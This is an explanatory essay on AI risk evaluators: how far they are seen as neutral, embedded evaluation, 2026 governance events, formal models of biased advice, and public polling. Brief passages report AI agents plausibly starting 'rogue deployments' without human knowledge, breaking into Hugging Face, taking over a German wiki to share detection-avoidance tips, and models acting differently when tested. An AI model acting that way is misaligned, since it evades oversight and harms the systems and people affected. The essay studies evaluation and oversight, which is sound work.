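# Whether AI risk evaluators are seen as neutral, and whether their findings are accepted

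## Who evaluates AI risks, and what it means for them to be neutral

An AI risk evaluator is a person or organization that tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm, or reviews its developer's safety claims, and reports the findings. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can help a novice carry out part of a biological attack, that it can break into a computer network unaided, or that a safeguard fails when someone tries to get around it. Few of the people who might act on these findings can check them, because much of the evidence is confidential and the rest takes expertise to understand. Legislators, judges and newspaper readers therefore mostly have to decide how much to trust the evaluator. That decision depends partly on whether the evaluator seems neutral, though how much this matters is an empirical question.

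### The kinds of evaluator

Evaluation starts with the developer, the company that builds and releases the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own risk-assessment teams and writes Risk Reports. Developers also commonly publish a system card with a new model, a document describing their tests and the results. Internal evaluators see the most, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries.

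METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit third-party evaluator, meaning that it is neither a developer nor a government. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models in-house. The resulting study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge, but could not have made them very robust.

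Commercial firms do similar work. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards under a partnership that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

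Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. State evaluators can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, also gave neutrality as a reason for outside testing in general, saying it can remove "real or perceived conflicts or biases". The paper cautioned that the science was too young for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

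### What an evaluator does, and what it needs from the developer

The AI Security Institute used four main techniques. In automated tests, a model answers large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal. In one common format, called capture the flag, the model has to find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a computer system. In red teaming, specialists work with the model directly and try to get dangerous help from it or bypass its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. A light round of automated testing takes a few days, and the most intensive tier can take several weeks.

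All of this leaves much to the evaluator's judgement, including which risks to examine and how hard to push the model. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. The institute's staff conceded that they were far from being able to claim that their tests reached the limit of a model's abilities. An evaluator who preferred a reassuring result could get one by stopping early, and someone who saw only the final score would have trouble detecting this.

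The evaluator also needs the model itself, preferably before release, and enough computing power to run it, which only the developer can supply. METR acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model. The evaluator also needs access to the company's internal documents, procedures and staff. The evaluator Apollo Research gives the reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026): a model used internally can do damage long before its public release, much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

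Evaluators may also need the developer's permission to publish. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Some contracts give the developer the right to redact material from the public report. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

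An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still not be neutral, because it may want to be invited to test the next model, and the developer decides whether to invite it. The worry is more familiar when the developer does pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

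### Independence in fact, independence in appearance, and uptake

"Neutral" can mean two things, and people who argue about evaluators often confuse them. Independence in fact means that money, ties and pressure do not sway the evaluator's judgement. Independence in appearance, or perceived neutrality, means that a reasonable and informed outsider would not suspect such influence. Accountants have long drawn the same distinction for the auditors of company accounts. A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway the evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Uptake, which is separate from neutrality, means that an audience believes a finding, cites it, admits it as evidence, or changes a decision because of it. An audience discounts a finding when it gives the finding less weight because of who produced it or paid for it.

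METR's experience in 2026 shows that an evaluator's independence, its appearance of independence and the acceptance of its findings need not go together. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of open-source AI software, and METR investigated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The article gives no sign that the tie altered a conclusion. The investigation may therefore have been independent, but the tie made it look less so. In November a METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed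 up model development led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suspicion of METR had not stopped them from using its work, although people already worried about the danger would have needed little persuading.

An evaluator can also appear neutral without being so. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man called Andy who starts an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation group. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he will get neither the job nor another invitation to evaluate unless his report is glowing, so he decides to write a favourable one. An outsider who knew only that Andy had left the company and held no shares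 in it might see nothing wrong.

What counts as uptake of a finding depends on the audience. A developer takes up a finding when it repairs a safeguard, tightens its monitoring or holds back a release. It can also quote a flattering result in a system card, but this is weaker evidence of the evaluator's influence because the developer gives up nothing. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that if findings have little influence on actual development decisions, having evaluators inside the company "may not amount to much".

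In court, uptake depends first on whether a judge admits the evaluator's report or testimony, and then on how much weight the judge or jury gives it. Public uptake is less clearly defined and harder to observe. People may believe a finding, repeat it, stop using a product or support a new law, and they may do one of these without the others. Uptake does not prove that a finding is correct, since an audience can act on a bad evaluation and ignore a good one.

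### Why the question became pressing in 2026

At the start of 2026, outside evaluation was common but loosely organised. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which rise as the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. They placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July, SB 315, that from January 2028 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already required its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

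After the Hugging Face breach, researchers discovered that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on avoiding detection. In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) connects these events with an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, arguing that the industry should slow down. As a first step, he called on every leading developer to take in embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He immediately committed Anthropic to doing this, with the evaluators having the same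 access as its own risk-assessment teams and a right to publish free of its editorial control.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Within days, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also publicly backed embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, took the five men's posts as its starting point. The signatories asked that developers not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings. They also asked for the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk work, a time limit on redactions, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. The letter does not rule out all payment by the developer.

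It was equally unclear who would do the job. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies, while people in the field answered that the research community had always been small and that former employees of developers were well suited to the work. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and one former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

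On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's support for embedded evaluators. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

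The companies have since taken different approaches. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced a narrower pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six taking part for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's part lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

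Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord, but said it fell short of what Altman had promised on 12 September.

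The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments are also voluntary, and they set no date by which an auditor must finish. Some officials and executives already doubt the independence of the field from which the companies will hire their auditors.

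### The evidence on acceptance

Three kinds of evidence help explain when audiences accept an evaluator's findings. Mathematical models of advice predict how a sensible listener would treat a source that may have a stake in the answer, but they don't measure how people actually respond. Surveys and experiments can isolate the effect of the source on belief by attributing the same claim to different sources, although respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. Field studies follow working auditors and real companies, so they can detect whether pay changes what auditors report and whether companies act on those reports. Much of that research comes from industries older than AI, and its lessons may not fully apply to AI.

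Conflict-of-interest rules and funding records show which ties exist. Those ties affect whether evaluators appear neutral, but the records can't show whether the ties influenced anyone's judgement. Accounts of the disputes between 2023 and 2026 are the most relevant evidence because they involve the actual evaluators, developers and findings. They are also the hardest to interpret, because the evaluator's reputation, the quality of the work and the politics of the moment all vary together. There are fewer court decisions, but judges often have to give written reasons, so the record can show why they relied on one expert's finding and not another's.

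## What theory predicts about findings from a source that may be biased

A legislator who reads that a new AI model is dangerous, and who cannot repeat the tests, has to judge both whether the model is dangerous and whether the evaluator would have reported danger even if it were not. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, the legislator should compare how likely the report would be if the model were dangerous with how likely it would be if the model were harmless. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more the report should raise the legislator's belief that the model is dangerous. If the evaluator would have written the report in either case, it should not change that belief.

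### A worked example

Suppose a reader puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. A neutral evaluator reports danger for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the evaluator flags 160 of them. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 safe ones. Since 160 of its 240 danger reports are right, a danger report should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 67%. The evaluator calls the other 760 models safe, 40 of them wrongly, so a safe report should lower the estimate to 5%.

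Another reader also starts at 20% but thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator always reports danger, perhaps because its donors fear AI. This reader expects danger reports on 180 of the 200 dangerous models and 440 of the 800 harmless ones. A danger report therefore raises this reader's belief that a model is dangerous only to 29%.

If the same suspected evaluator reports that the system is safe, the reader can conclude that the evaluator is neutral, because one that always reports danger would never have written that report. The reader's belief that the system is dangerous therefore falls to 5%, as it would if nobody had doubted the evaluator.

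A reader may instead think it 50% likely that the evaluator always reports "safe", perhaps because it wants the developer's next contract. That reader expects safe reports on 120 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones, so a safe report lowers the belief that a model is dangerous only to 14%. A danger report still raises it to 67%, as it would if the reader were sure the evaluator was unbiased.

| Reader's view of the evaluator | Belief after a danger report | Belief after a safe report |
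|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67% | 5% |
| 50% likely always to report danger | 29% | 5% |
| 50% likely always to report "safe" | 67% | 14% |

A finding opposite to what the audience thinks the evaluator would prefer is persuasive because the suspected bias cannot explain it. Two audiences that suspect opposite biases can also discount opposite findings from the same evaluator without either being irrational. An evaluator such as METR, which has published both reassuring and alarming findings, may have readers of both kinds.

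More evidence does not always bring these readers closer to agreement. Suppose two readers each start with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous, then read two independent reports, one finding danger and the other finding the model safe. The reader who suspects only the first evaluator, of reporting danger automatically, ends at 8%, while the reader who suspects only the second, of automatically reporting safety, ends at 56%. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) finds more generally that people who reason by Bayes' theorem can polarise on the same public information when they are uncertain, and disagree, about its bias.

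With these numbers, mild suspicion weakens alarming findings more than reassuring ones. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the evaluator would report danger whatever it found, the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous after a danger report falls from 67% to 52%. A 10% chance that the evaluator would report safety whatever it found raises the estimate after a safe report only from 5% to 7%. The effect on danger reports is larger because neutral evaluators rarely flag harmless models, so a 10% chance of automatic alarm nearly doubles the false alarms that the reader expects.

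Suspicion can also grow with each danger report. After one such report, the reader who was 50% sure of automatic alarm becomes 81% sure, because an evaluator that always raises the alarm would certainly have reported danger. If the evaluator then reports danger in an unrelated model that the reader also thought 20% likely to be dangerous, that estimate rises only to 23%. A single safe report would have ruled out automatic alarm.

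All of this depends on two strong assumptions, that the reader knows which way the suspected bias runs and that a biased evaluator tampers only in that direction. The evaluator need not tamper every time. If an alarmist changed only half of its safe results into danger reports, its remaining safe reports would be just as strong as evidence. But if it sometimes reported "safe" regardless of the evidence, to look balanced, a safe report would be weaker evidence. If it did this for one report in every five, belief would fall to 8%.

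A reader who trusts an evaluator's honesty can still doubt a reassuring result if the evaluator's tests are weak. Suppose an honest evaluator's tests catch only 30% of dangerous models. When it reports that a model is safe, the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 16%, a smaller drop than the suspected apologist's report produced.

In the example, discounting can reduce a report's effect to nothing but cannot reverse it. But studies of political decisions have found that negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion, which looks like motivated reasoning. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions under which a rational but suspicious voter would react in the same way. A backlash against a danger report therefore does not, by itself,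 prove that the audience has stopped reasoning.

The example also takes the 50% suspicion as given. *Learning Source Biases* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) models how a rational person might arrive at such a figure by comparing an unfamiliar source's reports with those of familiar ones. This works if the person judges the familiar sources correctly. Someone who mistakes a slanted newspaper for a neutral one will think that a neutral evaluator leans the other way.

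### How much an interested adviser can convey

The biased evaluators above report by a fixed rule. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead models an adviser who chooses its words for their effect on a decision-maker, and the decision-maker knows this. The adviser has information that the decision-maker lacks, sends a message, and is affected by the resulting decision. The message itself does not directly change either side's payoff, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

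Suppose a risk's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A regulator wants precautions that match the severity, and the evaluator wants them 10 points stricter. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual precautions and the ones it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the evaluator would add 10 to the true severity. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the evaluator would then add 20, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

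The evaluator can still credibly report a rough category. Suppose it reports "low" when severity is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to each report with the midpoint of its range, setting precautions at 15 or 65. When severity is exactly 30, the evaluator would like precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either response. Below that severity it prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. With a gap of 10 points between the precautions the two want, the evaluator can credibly use at most two categories. With a gap of 1 point it can use up to seven, and with a gap of 25 or more it can convey nothing.

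Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in, in every equilibrium. Under further assumptions, the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

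In this model, the evaluator never systematically fools the regulator, but its conflict of interest limits how much detail it can convey. This hurts the evaluator too, because the regulator won't believe an exact finding even when it is true. The evaluator therefore has a selfish reason to remove its conflicts of interest. However, the result depends on both sides knowing how far their preferences differ, and people disagree about how far an AI evaluator's preferences differ from theirs.

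Theory makes different predictions when readers can check the evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most models of direct communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Published evaluations fall somewhere between the two, because outsiders can sometimes rerun a test on a released model but cannot check what an evaluator saw in confidential documents.

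Withholding information can mislead even a rational reader. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of the theory of news bias, describes a model by Anderson and McLaren in which news firms can suppress unwelcome facts. When no bad news appears, the audience cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never had any. A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report creates the same ambiguity, even if the evaluator is honest.

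### Why a biased adviser can still be useful

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that under some reasonable conditions a decision-maker should prefer a biased adviser to a more neutral one. His argument concerns advice that is coarser than the evidence behind it, such as a plain yes or no. It does not depend on biased advice being cheaper or pleasant to hear.

Suppose the tests produce strong signs of danger in 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, and only weak signs in another 30% of dangerous models and 9% of harmless ones. The neutral evaluator reports danger on either kind of sign, and so flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the figures used above. A reluctant evaluator, who would rather see models released, reports danger only on strong signs.

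One official will delay a release only if the chance of danger exceeds 75%. The neutral evaluator's danger report raises this official's estimate to 67%, which is too low to change the decision, so consulting that evaluator is pointless. The reluctant evaluator's danger report raises the estimate to 93% and stops the release. A more cautious official will allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 10%. The neutral evaluator is more useful to this official, because its safe report lowers the estimate to 5%, while the reluctant evaluator's lowers it only to 11%. Gentzkow and colleagues explain this as delegation. Someone who acts on an adviser's yes or no has handed over the decision, and so wants an adviser who uses the same threshold they would.

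This gives more weight to findings that go against a source's expected bias. In the first example, a danger report from a suspected apologist counted as much as one from a neutral source. Here it counts for more, because the reluctant evaluator required stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy and argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader of a proposal's bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

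The drawback is that the reluctant evaluator misses half of the dangerous models, so this official never hears about them. It gives the answer the official already expected about 89% of the time. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Wing Suen, 2004) shows that a preference for like-minded advisers tends to reinforce what people already think and can polarise opinion. If information is costly, the resulting bias can become permanent.

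Bias may also affect how hard an evaluator searches for evidence. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as incentives*, consider advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but hold different beliefs about the facts. Advisers who disagree more with the decision-maker have more reason to search for evidence, partly to persuade, but they disclose less of what they find. In their model, the best choice is still an adviser who disagrees at least a little. For AI evaluation, this is a reason to choose evaluators who are worried about a model, since testers who stop early will miss things, and also a reason to require them to publish results that go against their concerns.

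The adviser who best informs a decision-maker may not be the one who best persuades others. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models a policymaker who favours a project but needs the vote of a more sceptical parliament. The policymaker learns most from an adviser who favours the project equally. Suppose the project's unknown benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and the policymaker gains an extra 2 from it regardless. The like-minded adviser recommends the project whenever the benefit exceeds −2, so a recommendation implies an average benefit of 4. A member of parliament who needs an average of 5 will vote no. An adviser with no leaning recommends the project only when the benefit is above zero, which implies an average of 5 and wins that member's vote. By the same logic, a developer whose main aim is to convince doubters should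 choose an evaluator closer to the doubters' position than it would choose for its own information.

### Why people rate a source higher when it agrees with them

People also use a finding to judge the evaluator that produced it. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, start from the fact that inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do. Someone who is fairly sure of the truth will therefore take a contradiction of it as a sign that the source is poor. Their example is a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A sceptical reader will conclude that the newspaper probably has bad information or bad judgement.

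Suppose an evaluator is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or ordinary, meaning right 70% of the time, and it reports danger. A reader who had put the chance of danger at 20% now thinks the evaluator is 34% likely to be excellent, while a reader who had put it at 70% thinks the evaluator is 55% likely to be excellent. They reach different conclusions even though neither suspects the evaluator of a motive or wants their own view confirmed. Praise for an evaluator's rigour from people who already agreed with it is therefore weak evidence that the work was rigorous.

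In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, high-quality news firms always report the truth, but ordinary ones protect their reputation by slanting stories towards what customers already believe. This happens even though customers want only accuracy and the firms want only profit. We can apply their formula to an ordinary evaluator whose tests are right 90% of the time and an audience that is 80% sure an AI model is safe. If the audience will never learn the truth, the evaluator reports "safe" in 23% of the cases where its tests indicated danger. If the audience is certain to learn the truth, the evaluator reports honestly. The theory therefore predicts little bias in weather forecasts, which people can soon check, and more in coverage of a foreign war.

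AI evaluations include both sorts of claim. Another team can soon check whether a released model can complete a particular hacking task. It may never become clear whether the model would have helped someone cause a catastrophe, particularly if the warning led the developer to fix the problem. The prediction also depends on whose opinion the evaluator needs. A news firm depends on its readers, but an evaluator may care more about the developer that grants it access or the donors who fund it, and their beliefs may differ from the public's.

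Competition might help because a rival can expose a slanted report, and Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition can reduce bias. Gentzkow and colleagues are less definite about markets where customers want sources that share their outlook. In those markets, competing firms may each serve one side. So having more evaluators would not guarantee more agreement. Evaluators could also do little to check one another if a developer showed the evidence to only one of them.

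### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

These models describe what a reader should believe. Other research examines why institutions use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. The best-known answer comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They compared cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, farming research and fisheries, and concluded that information influences action only when its audiences see it as sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate.

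Salience means relevance to a decision that someone is currently facing. Credibility means the work seems scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy means the process seems unbiased and fair, and considers the interests and concerns of the people it affects. In *So What?*, Cash (2005) phrased these as the questions "so what?", "do you believe it?" and "was it fair?"

Perceived neutrality affects two of these, credibility and legitimacy. Cash and colleagues define legitimacy partly as freedom from bias, but they also observe that people who cannot assess the science judge its credibility by who took part and whether "interests" decided the result. A suspicion of bias can therefore damage both. Audiences also judge differently, so one may accept a finding that another rejects. For example, a state survey may employ the best geologists and submit its work to peer review, yet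 local landowners may think it does not understand their land.

An assessment can do well on two counts and fail on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for governments that had little interest in the questions it addressed, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives, which was a complaint about legitimacy.

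Involving decision-makers in research can keep it relevant by helping scientists ask useful questions, but it can also hurt the work's credibility by making it look political. Embedded AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because working inside a developer lets them study the risks that matter to its decisions but makes them look closer to the company.

The trade-off can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers helped set the questions for a computer model of the aquifer beneath the Great Plains. Federal and university scientists supplied the expertise, with peer review, and local officials who answered to several of the parties acted as go-betweens. Cash and colleagues judged that the result met all three tests. In the late 1990s, several Texas water districts without such links were ready to limit pumping but did not have the information to convince their constituents.

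The evidence for this framework comes from comparing cases, so it cannot show how much legitimacy adds once credibility is held fixed. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but do not measure them, and they had found no formula for balancing the three qualities. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* questions the choice of criteria itself. It draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers, mostly about urban water, and argues that the three criteria reflect how scientists see the matter. The policymakers' experience pointed instead to applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Fairness is not on that list, but the interviewees were officials, who may care less about it than the people their decisions affect.

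The formal models almost entirely leave out legitimacy. The readers in them care about the truth and the results of acting on it, so who chose the evaluator, which risks it examined and whom it consulted matter only as clues to whether the report is accurate. Letterie and Swank do write that advice can support "political legitimacy", but they mean that it can persuade a majority that a project is worthwhile. A person might accept that an AI model is 67% likely to be dangerous and still object, however good the evidence for that figure, that a private group picked by the developer or by a few officials should not have decided how much danger is acceptable.

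## Surveys and experiments on whose findings people believe

Polls about AI testing mostly measure legitimacy by asking who should test AI models or write the rules for them. Respondents can answer without seeing any test results. To learn whether the source of a finding affects how much people believe it, researchers have to show people a finding and vary the source. They have done this with drug trials and climate science, and the reactions they measured do not always match what people tell pollsters.

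### Who people want to test AI

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition between countries, asked American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The first two shares add up to 120%, so people could choose more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both the experts and the government. Those respondents, at least, did not see independent testing as a replacement for government testing.

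More people supported companies writing rules jointly than separately. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules, but 53% said that companies should work out a shared set, about the same as the 54% who wanted the government to write the rules.

Polls found a similar preference for experts before most of the current evaluators were well known. In 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned polls in nine countries ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. Agreement that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for a government-backed institute doing so ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, and was 62% in the UK. Part of the gap between the two questions may come from the wording, since it is easier to agree that somebody should test a product than to endorse a new public body.

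The highest figures come from questions that give people little chance to say they are unsure. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults and found that 89% supported independent review of AI systems before deployment, and 89% supported making companies disclose their safety-test results (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*). The four answers to the disclosure question ranged from strong support to strong opposition and accounted for all respondents, so nobody could answer "not sure".

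The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. TIME describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, but its question on testing gave arguments on both sides. Respondents read that government experts were testing advanced models for national-security risks, that supporters hoped to catch serious dangers early, and that critics feared too much government influence over private companies and slower American progress. Of the respondents, 59% supported government testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were unsure. This result differs from Verasight's by 30 points, but the two polls also differed in format and in what they told people, so the gap doesn't measure how much more people trust independent reviewers than the government.

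In the same poll, 62% preferred government-led standards, with the government checking whether companies met them, while 24% preferred company-led standards, with companies checking themselves. The question did not include an outside evaluator as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offered American adults more options when it asked who should determine how such AI develops. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the top three choices, and the companies developing AI came fourth. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters found little agreement on who should regulate AI, although eight in ten favoured careful development.

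### Wanting a test without trusting the tester

Support for government testing does not imply confidence in the government. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that the parties had changed places in the meantime. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

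| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

A Democrat held the presidency in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so the most likely explanation is that many people answered a question about "the government" by thinking about who was running it. An election could therefore change who trusts a government evaluator, even if its work and standards stay the same.

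In the AI Policy Institute's poll, four months after Pew's, 67% of Democrats nevertheless preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, and 70% wanted the government to review advanced models before release whether or not the company agreed. Different people answered the two polls, but the opinions are compatible, because someone can doubt that officials will do this well and still prefer them to companies checking themselves.

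Republicans in the institute's poll were more favourable than Democrats to testing by government experts, by 65% to 56%, but each party had only about 350 respondents, so the gap could be chance. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, found that 79% of Kamala Harris voters backed the White House's plan to evaluate AI before its release, with 5% opposed. This is hard to reconcile with 56% support among Democrats for something so similar, unless question wording matters a great deal.

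Distrust of the government extends to both parties. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

None of these questions measures whether people would believe an official finding. The closest figures come from the same centre's study with USAFacts, an organization that publishes government data (AP-NORC, 2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell from 26% to 16% for health care and from 26% to 18% for inflation and the cost of living. If people regarded findings about AI in the same way, few would be inclined to believe CAISI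 at first. But they may not, because voters hold politicians responsible for inflation and health care, and a technical test of a model might seem less political.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust in organizations to use AI responsibly, meaning the share of people who trust them minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14 points, news organizations −22, and the federal government lower still. The question was about using AI, not reporting on it. But most people who hear about an evaluation will hear about it from a news organization, so they may have to trust the journalist as well as the evaluator.

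### Scientists and ministers in the UK

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute, surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 about how far they trusted various sources to give accurate information about science and technology. DSIT (2026) reports that 75% trusted university scientists at least a fair amount, the same share as for health charities, but only 38% trusted ministers or members of parliament. More than half trusted each of the other sources.

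The AI Security Institute doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it employs scientists but answers to a minister. The survey cannot show which of these would matter more to the public. People might be more likely to believe the institute's findings if they appeared in a technical report under its researchers' names than in a minister's speech, but that is a guess.

As in the United States, distrust did not reduce the demand for official action. In the department's survey, 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger regulation, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said it was important that AI be regulated independently and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. In the same poll, 84% were concerned the government would put the technology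 sector's needs ahead of the public's, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

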